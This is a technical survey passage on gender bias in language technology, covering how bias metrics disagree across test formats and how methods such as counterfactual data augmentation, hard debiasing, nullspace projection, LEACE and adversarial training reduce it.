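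Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the WEAT scores of word embeddings and the bias of systems built on them, across hundreds of trained models. The correlation was moderately high in a handful of conditions, but in most it was absent or negative. Where it was negative, embeddings with lower WEAT scores tended to produce more biased systems. They advise researchers to test for bias directly in the application.

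Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that comparisons of intrinsic and extrinsic metrics often involved two different biases. For example, one of the WEAT lists concerns mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations, and an embedding could easily be biased about school subjects but not about jobs. They repeated the experiment with words taken from the extrinsic tests. For WinoBias they used its occupations and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her", and for hate speech detection they picked words characteristic of hateful tweets and of each group. They then found moderate to high correlations with some of the extrinsic measures, but little or none with the others.

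*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found similar evidence for language models. An earlier study had found a strong correlation between an intrinsic and an extrinsic measure taken on the same data. *Choose Your Lenses* repeated the analysis with the intrinsic measure taken on WinoBias instead, and the correlation almost disappeared (r² = 0.025, meaning the intrinsic score accounted for 2.5% of the variation in the extrinsic one).

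Katô and Miyao's objection is good, but it doesn't make intrinsic measures useful for most purposes. These measures seem to predict an application's bias only if they are built from that application's data, and sometimes not even then. Someone who has that data can usually test the application itself. An intrinsic measure could still save time, for instance when comparing hundreds of embeddings for one known task.

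Tests for language models have similar problems. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compares several intrinsic scores of five language models with the models' bias on BiasInBios. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with that bias. CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly, which the survey attributes to the faults that Blodgett and colleagues found. Five models are too few to rank the measures confidently, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), reviewing later work, also notes that intrinsic measures can disagree with one another and that a model's score can change while its behaviour stays the same.

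### How the answer format changes the result

Even when researchers measure a model's answers directly, the result depends on the answer format. Merzlyakova and colleagues gave three fairly small models 360 gender questions from BBQ in three formats. The first was BBQ's usual multiple choice, with the answers in every possible order. In the second, each answer became a statement, such as "The boy is bad at math", and the models rated their agreement on scales of different lengths. In the third, the models answered in their own words, and a larger model, Qwen2.5, matched each reply to one of the original options. The researchers ran every question ten times in each version.

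The table shows the bias scores for ambiguous questions, in per cent:

| Model | Multiple choice | Agreement scale | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 |

Of the three models, Mistral was the most biased in multiple choice and the least biased in free-form answers, while Gemma was the reverse. A company looking for the least biased model would choose differently depending on the format. The order of the multiple-choice options also affected the scores. On questions with words such as "man" and "woman", Mistral scored 7.4% with the options ordered unknown, male, female, and 30.7% with them ordered male, unknown, female.

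Mistral's bias score is low in free text mostly because it answered "unknown" to 97.5% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 63.5% in multiple choice. This may be a real improvement, since "unknown" is the right answer and people normally talk to chatbots in free text. But Merzlyakova and colleagues point out that Qwen sometimes gave a definite answer but labelled it "unknown", so a low score doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

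A different problem with the agreement scale is that opposite ratings can cancel out. About a quarter of Gemma's ratings expressed strong agreement with a stereotype, but equally strong ratings in the other direction brought its score to −0.1%, which is nearly neutral. People who are unsure tend to choose the middle of such a scale, but these models often didn't.

The exact figures probably don't apply to the largest models, which Merzlyakova and colleagues didn't test. The agreement scale also changes the question as well as the format, because a model can agree with both "The boy is bad at math" and "The girl is bad at math" but can't choose both in multiple choice. Still, comparing models' BBQ scores is of little use unless we know that the format and answer order were the same.

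### When equal treatment is the wrong target

Nearly all of these tests assume that a fair system treats groups alike. Wang and colleagues, whose paper won one of ACL's prizes in 2025, argue that this assumption is sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, Claude incorrectly answers that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignored all group differences would do perfectly well on 32 of them. DiscrimEval counts it as bias if a model's answer about whether to go on a date with someone depends on that person's age or gender.

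They also distinguish tests by what a correct answer depends on. Descriptive tests concern facts, such as whether women are over-represented in an occupation, and normative tests concern values, such as who should get a loan. A third kind, which they call correlation tests, doesn't specify whether the output should match the world as it is or as it should be. For example, researchers might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". More than half of the existing test sets were correlation tests.

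Wang and colleagues then wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions, four descriptive and four normative. In each set, half of the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half for treating them the same. One of the legal questions is whom a synagogue may restrict its search to when hiring an executive director. (The answer is Reform Jews, because US law lets religious organisations prefer their own members.) They use two scores. DiffAware is the share of the first half that the model answers correctly. CtxtAware shows whether the model distinguishes only when it should:

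CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated the same)

Neither DiffAware nor CtxtAware is enough alone. A model that always distinguished between groups, and picked the correct group whenever there was one, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored nearly perfectly on BBQ and DiscrimEval but seldom above 0.75 on DiffAware or CtxtAware, where random guessing scores about 0.33. Among the ten models, the more capable ones scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its DiffAware score and could make it retract a correct answer about which occupations employ more women.

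The descriptive half of this argument is hard to dispute. If the US military draft has applied only to men, a test that rewards a model for denying it is a bad test. The normative half is more open to objection because its "correct" answers depend on contested values. One set of questions is about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or White Americans into certain occupations. For jobs in which Black Americans are under-represented, "no additional effort" counts as wrong. Many Americans would give that answer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that US law has been moving in that direction. They say that people with other values may prefer other tests, and advise against averaging the eight scores. The scores also combine questions about gender with many about race, religion and nationality, so they don't measure how well a model handles gender in particular.

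It is also unclear why models do badly. A low DiffAware score might mean that a model doesn't know about the relevant differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models often know about these differences but fall back on equal treatment as an easier rule, much as people replace a hard question with an easy one. They tested this on the four normative sets with ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, by having each model decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment before answering the question. This method gave a higher DiffAware score than four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test set. One of those four included a solved pair of examples from the same test.

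That result fits their explanation, but a model can also raise its DiffAware score by distinguishing between groups too readily. Zhang and colleagues found better evidence inside the models. They identified artificial neurons that responded to each of the two principles and switched them off. DiffAware fell by about 17% on average without the neurons for difference, and the share of correct equal-treatment answers fell by about 35% without those for equal treatment. Switching off the same number of random neurons had much less effect. So the models seem to represent the idea that groups sometimes differ in ways that matter. But they may fail to use it, since in some cases Zhang and colleagues corrected the model's first decision and its final answers got no better, or got worse.

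## How can bias be reduced in training text and word vectors?

Much of the early work on mitigation changed either the text a model learns from or the word vectors produced from that text.

### Swapping the gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds to the training text a copy with the gendered words swapped. If the text contains "The doctor ran because he is late", the copy contains "The doctor ran because she is late", and a model trained on both sees doctors with each pronoun equally often. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave the method its name. For a data set D of inputs x with correct answers y, and a swap c, they define it as

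augmented data = D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) in D}

The answer y stays the same because the pronoun refers to the doctor in both sentences, so a model gains nothing in training by treating them differently.

The swap relies on a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "waiter" and "waitress". Simple substitution fails on "her", which should become "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "her house", so the program must first identify the part of speech. Lu and colleagues also leave a word unchanged when it refers to someone named in the text, because otherwise "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth".

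They tested CDA on two coreference systems and a small language model. They measured bias as the average absolute difference, across occupations, between the scores a system gives an occupation with "he" and with "she". In the first coreference system, CDA lowered bias from 3.00 to 1.03 and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary text (the F1 score rose from 67.2 to 67.4 out of 100). Replacing the system's word vectors with debiased ones lowered bias only to 2.03, while doing both lowered it to 0.51.

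The two methods did not always combine well. The second system keeps adjusting its word vectors as it trains. When Lu and colleagues used CDA and then debiased the vectors after training, the system came to favour women about as strongly as some of the other versions had favoured men, and it lost three points of accuracy. In the language model, debiasing the vectors after training raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text, from 83 to 1,128, because the rest of the network had adapted to the old vectors. CDA raised it by less than one point.

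Plain swapping reduced the language model's bias by 85%, and the more careful version reduced it by 46%. But the test sentences were also made by plain swapping, and Lu and colleagues say one would expect it to do well.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), who created the WinoBias test set, arrived at the same idea independently. They found that over 80% of the people referred to with gendered pronouns in OntoNotes, the standard training text for coreference, are male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely to include a job title as mentions of women. To make a gender-swapped copy of the text, they first replaced names with codes, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". They then paid crowdworkers to rewrite phrases for the opposite gender, extracted swapping rules from the rewrites, and trained the systems on the original and swapped text together.

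The table shows how a neural coreference system did on the harder WinoBias sentences, the ones with no grammatical clue to the answer:

| F1 score | Before | After swapping, anonymising names and debiasing the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-stereotypical sentences | 74.9 | 62.4 |
| Anti-stereotypical sentences | 47.7 | 60.3 |
| Gap | 27.2 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary text (OntoNotes) | 67.2 | 66.5 |

The gap nearly disappeared, but the average score over the two kinds of sentence stayed at about 61, because the system got better at sentences about female physicians and worse, by the same amount, at sentences about male ones. It had stopped relying on a shortcut but was no better at interpreting the sentences. For someone who wants equal treatment this is a success, and the score on ordinary text fell by less than a point.

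### Names, lists and nonsense

Swapping can produce sentences that are seldom true. "She gave birth" becomes "he gave birth", and a model that trains on enough of these learns something wrong about the world. The word lists also have problems. The one used by Lu and colleagues pairs "governor" with "matron" and "manager" with "manageress". In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out that pairing "manager" with "manageress" may do harm, since it treats "manager" as a male word when most people now use it for anyone. Words like "breastfeed" have no partner, and a list of pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

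Names are a bigger problem, because the rule against changing gendered words that refer to a named person, such as Queen Elizabeth, can make bias worse. Suppose a text says that Tom is an executive and that "he is a successful and powerful" one. The program leaves "he" alone because it refers to Tom, so the copy repeats the sentence unchanged, and the training text now links "he" with executives twice as often as before. Replacing names with codes avoids this, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) notes that real text contains names, so the associations they carry remain when the system is in use.

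Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired every male name with a female one that is about as common and as strongly gendered. If a program replaced James with a rare name such as Sybil, Sybil would appear mostly in contexts that used to be male and would become a new marker for them. If it replaced John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have, many of the swaps would not change the gender.

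Counterfactual data substitution, a variant of counterfactual data augmentation, avoids duplicating the text. For each document, the program has a 50% chance of swapping all the gendered words and otherwise swaps none. The text keeps its original length, and its word counts look more natural than those of a fully duplicated text, in which nearly every word occurs an even number of times.

### Languages with grammatical gender

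In Spanish, changing the gender of a single word can make a sentence ungrammatical. "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" means "The German engineer is very skilled". Making the engineer a woman requires changing four of the six words: "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". In Hebrew, the verb may have to change too.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-step method for changing gender in a sentence. A program first analyses the sentence's grammar, including which word depends on which. It then changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person, works out which other words must change as a result, and looks up or generates their new forms.

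The third step is the hard one. Each word i has a tag mᵢ, such as "feminine singular", and the program looks for the most probable set of tags under the model

P(tags | sentence structure) ∝ ∏ φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

where the product runs over all pairs of words i and j that are linked in the grammar. The factor ψ is high when two linked words agree as their roles require, for example an adjective and its noun. The factor φ is higher when a word keeps its old tag, so the program changes no more than it must. The scores for ψ come from text that linguists have annotated, so nobody has to write out the rules of agreement for each language.

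The method got about 90% of word forms right in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun that the researchers changed by hand. It handles phrases such as "an engineer and a writer" poorly, because two nouns joined by "and" normally don't need the same gender and the program can't detect that both refer to one person.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the probabilities of phrases such as "el ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) and "la ingeniera buena". Their method reduced the imbalance by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Simple swapping reduced it in only some of the languages and could damage the grammar. The Spanish model trained on text swapped this way gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than "el ingeniero bueno".

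### Swapped text for a pretrained model

CDA is still in use. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) applied it to BERT, a Google language model that fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides, in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*. Training BERT from scratch on swapped text would take a lot of computing power, so they continued training the finished model on about 6,800 sentences from news text, half of them swapped copies.

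They also devised the measure. It uses 51 sentence templates, such as "[blank] dreams of being a good engineer", and the 60 occupations from Winogender:

score = mean over occupations of | mean over templates of log₂(P(he) / P(she)) |

A score of 0 means that the two pronouns are equally probable. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, started at 1.27, which means that one pronoun was about 2.4 times as probable as the other for a typical occupation. After the extra training, the score was 0.08, a ratio of about 1.06. The score fell from 2.51 to 0.36 for "his" and "her", and from 1.37 to 0.44 for male and female names.

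These reductions are large, but the test was easy. Hossain and colleagues picked training sentences that contained one of the 60 occupations used in the test, so the score doesn't show whether the model also treats other jobs more evenly, let alone traits or activities. Opposite preferences in different templates can also cancel out in the score. The researchers didn't run WinoBias or any other established bias test on the new models. They checked for side effects only by having the models judge whether film reviews were positive, and BERT-base scored about 92% before and after. The method also didn't work for two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which split many job titles into pieces.

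### Telling the translator who is speaking

Gender tagging adds the speaker's gender to the training text, whereas CDA balances the gender information already there. The English sentence "I am happy" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but a French translator has to choose between "je suis heureux" for a man and "je suis heureuse" for a woman. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019) used speeches from the European Parliament, where men spoke about two-thirds of the sentences. They put the word "FEMALE" or "MALE" at the start of every English sentence and trained models to translate from English into ten languages.

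They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. French improved most, from 37.8 to 39.3. French sentences in which a woman refers to herself gained 1.25 points, compared with 0.66 for those in which a man does. The effects in other languages were small. Italian and Danish improved by about 0.3 points, Spanish got slightly worse although its adjectives agree with the speaker's gender, and Finnish, which has no grammatical gender, lost about half a point. Even with the tag, the French system sometimes gave a woman a masculine adjective.

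Part of the gain came from word choice. In the French speeches, men use "crois" ("believe") more often than women do, while both use the less assertive "pense" ("think") about equally. Vanmassenhove and colleagues count matching such habits as an improvement. But a translation system that learned them could make a woman sound less certain than a man who had said the same thing in English, which would be gender bias under several of the field's definitions.

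Tagging also requires knowing the speaker's gender. The European Parliament publishes the names of its speakers, but a person who pastes an email into a translator normally gives no such information. Sun and colleagues add that collecting gender information takes time and memory, and that developers may need to redesign a translation model to process the tags correctly.

### Removing a direction from the word vectors

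The best-known method changes the word vectors and leaves the text as it is. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) called it hard debiasing. It is based on the observation that the differences between the vectors for "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "daughter" and "son" all point in roughly the same direction.

The differences between the paired words' vectors don't all point in exactly the same direction, partly because words have several meanings. For example, one can "man" a station, and a law can "grandfather" an old rule. So Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs. They subtracted the midpoint of each pair from both of its word vectors, then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the results varied most. This direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than the top direction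 does for random vectors. Scaled to length 1, it is the gender direction, g.

The next step, neutralising, takes each word that ought to be neutral, subtracts the part of its vector w that lies along g, and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g) g) / ‖w − (w·g) g‖

In an invented three-dimensional embedding, the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0), with positive numbers for male. The projection w·g is the first coordinate of a word's vector w, and neutralising the word sets that coordinate to 0.

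| Word | Original vector | After neutralising | Similarity to "engineer" before | Similarity to "engineer" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.3, 0.9, 0.3) | (0, 0.95, 0.32) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| mechanic | (0.4, 0.85, 0.35) | (0, 0.92, 0.38) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| nurse | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.87) | (0, 0.33, 0.95) | 0.41 | 0.61 |

Neutralising alone isn't enough, because words like "grandfather" and "grandmother" differ in more than gender. Suppose their vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The neutralised nurse has a similarity of 0.20 to the grandfather and 0.26 to the grandmother, so a trace of the stereotype survives. The last step, equalising, gives both members of such a pair the same vector except for opposite amounts of gender. If μ is the average of the pair and ν is μ without its part along g, then each member e becomes

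e′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (e_g − μ_g) / ‖e_g − μ_g‖

where the subscript g marks the part of a vector that lies along g. In the example, ν is (0, 0.7, 0) and the new vectors are (0.71, 0.7, 0) and (−0.71, 0.7, 0). The nurse now has a similarity of 0.23 to both, and every other neutralised word is also equally close to the two.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' method requires someone to decide which words are neutral. They used dictionary definitions to list 218 words that have a gender by definition, then trained a classifier to find more, which brought the total to 6,449 out of 3 million. The method neutralises all the other words. The classifier's F-score was only 0.63 out of 1 in testing, so the list probably contains many mistakes.

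To test the result, they had a program generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten US crowdworkers about each one. A majority considered 19% of them stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the debiased one completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed.

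Hard debiasing also removed some gender information that it should have kept. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested embeddings trained on news text with harmless family analogies, such as "boy" is to "girl" as "nephew" is to "niece". The error rate was 9.3% without debiasing and 27.1% with the best version of hard debiasing. CDA reduced the error rate.

### "Lipstick on a Pig"

In the table above, the vectors for "engineer" and "mechanic" are still almost identical after neutralising, and the vector for "nurse" is still some distance from both. No word has any gender left in its first coordinate, but anyone who knows that "mechanic" leaned male before neutralising can guess that "engineer" did too. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that the same thing happens in real embeddings.

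The researchers took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that have a gender by definition. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the words into two groups based only on their debiased vectors. The groups matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. The researchers also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others.

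Gender-neutral GloVe, a method that Jieyu Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, trains new vectors instead of editing old ones. An extra term in the loss function pushes male and female words apart in the last coordinate and keeps neutral words free of gender in all the others. A developer can then delete the last coordinate after training.

| | Hard debiasing: before | Hard debiasing: after | Gender-neutral GloVe: standard version | Gender-neutral GloVe: debiased version |
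|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts former gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would give 50% in every cell. A word's neighbours also still reflected its original bias. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The number of previously male-biased words near a profession still correlated with the profession's original bias (0.61 after hard debiasing, 0.75 before).

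Gonen and Goldberg argue that this grouping matters more than the analogies, which they call "party tricks". If past employers favoured men, a program that sorts CVs can learn to give more weight to words typical of men's CVs, even if the word "she" never appears. The debiased vectors still make those words easy to group.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had described this problem in 2016, calling it "indirect bias". They found that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and calculated that gender explained 67% of its similarity to "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" ranked lower among the words nearest to "softball". They considered this promising but had no general measure of indirect bias. Gonen and Goldberg introduced one and found that hard debiasing removed little of the bias it measured.

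It is unclear how much of the remaining structure is bias. "Engineer" and "mechanic" are close partly because both jobs involve machines, which a good embedding ought to represent. Gonen and Goldberg's most male words included "teammate" and "knee surgery", and the most female ones "watercolors" and "sew". An algorithm could separate these fairly well by topic even in a world without stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues make a similar point about "mathematician" and "geometry", as do Hall Maudslay and colleagues about "engineer" and "car". So 50% is probably the wrong target for these tests, and nobody has said what the right one is. But the argument about CVs doesn't depend on why the words cluster, since an employer's program can discriminate by topic just as well.

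Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that swapping names in the training text weakened the match between word clusters and gender more than editing vectors did. Swapping reduced the match by 49% on average, on a standard measure of how well clusters fit a set of labels, while hard debiasing with the same list of names reduced it by 11% on news text and 1% on Wikipedia. Even so, a classifier could recover the former gender of 88.9% of the biased words in the Wikipedia embedding.

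### Removing many directions

If gender remains after one direction is gone, an obvious reply is to keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let a program find the directions instead of choosing word pairs by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, w·x, and compares it with a threshold.
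2. Project all vectors onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of points where w·x = 0. The classifier now gives every word the same score and is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and stop when none does better than guessing.

Step 2 is neutralising with w in place of the gender direction. The aim is linear guarding, where no linear classifier can predict gender better than always guessing the more common gender.

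Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than chance. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still got 85.0% right. They had expected this, since INLP is designed to stop only linear classifiers.

The guarantee also holds only for the data as a whole. In a collection of biographies, gender may be unpredictable overall but still predictable among the nurses. For such data, Ravfogel and colleagues train each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

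Each round of INLP removes at least one dimension, including some information unrelated to gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection prevents linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbs words' nearest neighbours less. This projection removes the direction from the average female vector to the average male one. INLP scored better on the Word Embedding Association Test, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer recover gender, and the paper concludes that the extra rounds are unlikely to be removing subtler forms of bias.

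### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough by proving that vectors linearly guard gender if and only if the average vector is the same for both genders. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If the averages are equal, the classifier gives both groups the same score on average, and varying its scores around that average cannot lower its expected loss under any convex loss function, which includes the usual ones. So the classifier can do no better than ignoring the vectors and giving the same answer every time.

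There are many ways to make two averages equal. LEACE, which is short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. It has an exact formula, so there are no rounds of training:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

E[X] is the average of all vectors. W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that with two genders, P covers at most one direction.

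Gender can be linearly guarded and still be predictable from word vectors. Suppose that on some line the male words sit at −1 and 1 and two female words both sit at 0. The averages are equal, so gender is linearly guarded and LEACE would change nothing. But the rule "male if the distance from 0 is more than a half" classifies all four words correctly. Even a single cut at 0.5 gets three of the four right, which is possible because the theorem is about expected loss, not the number of correct answers.

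How much this matters depends on where a developer applies the method. The last layer of a neural classifier is usually linear, so if the method has removed linear information about gender from the vectors that enter it, the layer can't learn to use gender in the ordinary way. Ravfogel and colleagues built their fair classifiers like this. Word vectors, however, enter at the bottom of a network, below many non-linear layers, any of which might recover gender, as the small neural network did with 85% accuracy. *LEACE* partly addresses this problem by noting that networks seem to represent many features linearly, so linear erasure may often be enough, particularly if applied at every layer.

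Other researchers have tried directly to stop non-linear classifiers from recovering gender. *Shielded Representations* (2023) follows the same loop as INLP, but trains a neural network in each round and moves every vector so that the network can no longer predict gender from it. Another group of methods, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls distributional erasure, aims to make the vectors statistically independent of gender, so that no classifier could recover it.

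Stronger erasure removes more information besides gender. In the three-word example, the direction from the neutralised nurse to the average of the engineer and the mechanic contains the remaining gender information, but also the difference between nursing and engineering. Removing this direction from the neutralised vectors, as they were before rescaling, leaves all three words at about (0, 0.58, 0.61), so they can no longer be told apart by gender or occupation. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and lose far less, but as long as women and men hold different jobs, information about jobs is partly information about gender. A method called SPLINCE tries to limit the loss by preserving the vectors' covariance with the label a system is supposed to predict, such as occupation, while still preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender.

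## How can bias be reduced in trained models and their answers?

A deep network can recover gender from debiased word vectors, and most people now use finished chatbots whose training text they can't change. Other methods therefore change what a network learns to do or how a finished model produces its answers.

### A second network that guesses gender

Adversarial training adds a second network, the adversary. The main network does its normal task, such as predicting a person's occupation from a biography. The adversary receives the main network's output, or one of its internal representations, and guesses the person's gender. The two networks train together with opposed aims:

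minimise over θ, maximise over φ: L_task(θ) − λ · L_gender(θ, φ)

θ stands for the weights of the main network and φ for those of the adversary. L_task is the main network's error and L_gender is the adversary's. Training adjusts φ to reduce L_gender, and adjusts θ to reduce L_task while increasing L_gender. λ sets how much increasing L_gender counts relative to reducing L_task. If half of the people are women, an adversary with no useful information does best by giving each gender a probability of 50%, for an error of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training has worked if the adversary can't get its error below that.

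Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell explained in 2018 that the kind of fairness depends on what the adversary receives. If it receives only the predicted occupation, the main network has to predict "nurse" equally often for men and women, even if most nurses in the data are women. If it also receives the correct occupation, only differences in the main network's mistakes can help it guess gender, so the main network learns to make mistakes at the same rate for both genders.

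Adversarial training can use a non-linear adversary, so it can remove information that linear projections leave behind. But an adversary's failure to find the information doesn't guarantee that it is gone, since the adversary may be too weak to detect it. Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg found in 2018 that even when the adversary did no better than chance, a new classifier trained on the same representations could recover characteristics of a text's author.

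### Holding predictions to a ratio

In 2017 Zhao and colleagues left the trained model alone and changed how it picks its answers. Their photo-labelling software scores every possible label and picks the highest. They added a condition for each activity, where b* is the share of men in the training pictures and γ is a margin of 0.05:

b* − γ ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b* + γ

The counts cover all the new pictures together, so the program can't check the condition one picture at a time, and finding the best labels for thousands of pictures at once is very hard. Zhao and colleagues used Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each strict condition with an adjustable penalty λ that starts at 0:

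1. Give every picture its highest-scoring label after applying the penalties.
2. Calculate by how much the labels exceed each limit, multiply this by 0.1 and add it to λ, which can't go below 0.
3. Repeat until the labels meet every condition, or for 100 rounds.

Suppose the model labels 84 of 100 cooks as women. Women's share of cooks in the training data was 0.66, so the limit is 0.71. The excess is 0.29 × 84 − 0.71 × 16 = 13, and λ becomes 1.3. In the next round, "woman" loses 1.3 points relative to "man" in every cooking picture. The label changes to "man" only where the model had scored "woman" higher by less than 1.3 points.

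In the real test, the share of men among the cooks rose from 16% to 20%, still far from the 33% in the training pictures. The table shows the overall results on test pictures for two programs, one that labels activities and one that labels objects near a person:

| | Activities: before | Activities: after | Objects: before | Objects: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
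| Labels outside the margin | 149 of 212 | 102 of 212 | 38 of 66 | 16 of 66 |
| Performance (%) | 24.14 | 24.01 | 45.40 | 45.38 |

The method removed 40% to 48% of the amplification with almost no loss in performance, but nearly half of the activities stayed outside the margin. It worked least well for activities with little skew in the training data. Zhao and colleagues think the bias there comes from the pictures, so a penalty that ignores them can't correct it.

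Constrained prediction also needs a large batch of cases and a fixed list of labels to count. A chatbot answers one question at a time in free text, so the method suits classifiers better.

### An early comparison of five techniques

By 2021 there were many techniques for reducing bias in language models, but their inventors had tested them in different ways. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared five of them on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Two trained the model further on Wikipedia, either with swapped words (counterfactual data augmentation, CDA) or with more dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and may keep it from learning unwanted associations. Two others, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and SentenceDebias, removed gender directions from the model's representations.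 SentenceDebias extends hard debiasing from words to sentences.

The fifth, Self-Debias, which Timo Schick and colleagues published in 2021, changes only the choice of words. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, once normally and once after a sentence that describes the text as discriminating against people because of their gender. If a word is more probable after that sentence, the program multiplies its normal probability by e^(λΔ), where Δ is the normal probability minus the other one. With λ = 50, a word whose probability rises from 0.10 to 0.14 has a Δ of −0.04, so its normal probability is cut to about 14% of its original value before rescaling.

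These are the results for gender in GPT-2. The ideal score is 50 on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and lower perplexity is better:

| Technique | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 56.9 | 30.2 |
| CDA | 64.0 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.4 | 57.6 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 60.2 | 53.4 | 42.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 56.1 | 56.1 | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | 60.8 | 56.1 | 31.9 |

SentenceDebias had the best StereoSet score but more than doubled the model's perplexity, so part of the improvement may only reflect a worse language model. Meade and colleagues concluded that this makes it hard to know whether some of the techniques worked.

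Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest debiasing method because it lowered bias scores for gender, race and religion fairly consistently. INLP lowered the gender scores more than Self-Debias did in both BERT and GPT-2. But when they used INLP against racial bias in BERT, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 62.3% to 68.0%.

The techniques hardly affected the models' usefulness for other tasks. After further training on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the debiased versions of BERT and GPT-2 had average scores within 1.5 points of the originals. Meade and colleagues suggest that this training lets a model relearn whatever the tasks need. It might also let the model relearn the bias, but they didn't test this.

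Later comparisons haven't produced a clear winner either. *GRADIEND* (2025) compared up to seven approaches on seven models and averaged their ranks because results can be inconsistent across models and measures.

### Training on pairs of answers

Developers of chatbots commonly train them on preferences, meaning pairs of answers to the same prompt with a mark on the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a simple way to do this. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

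L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy.

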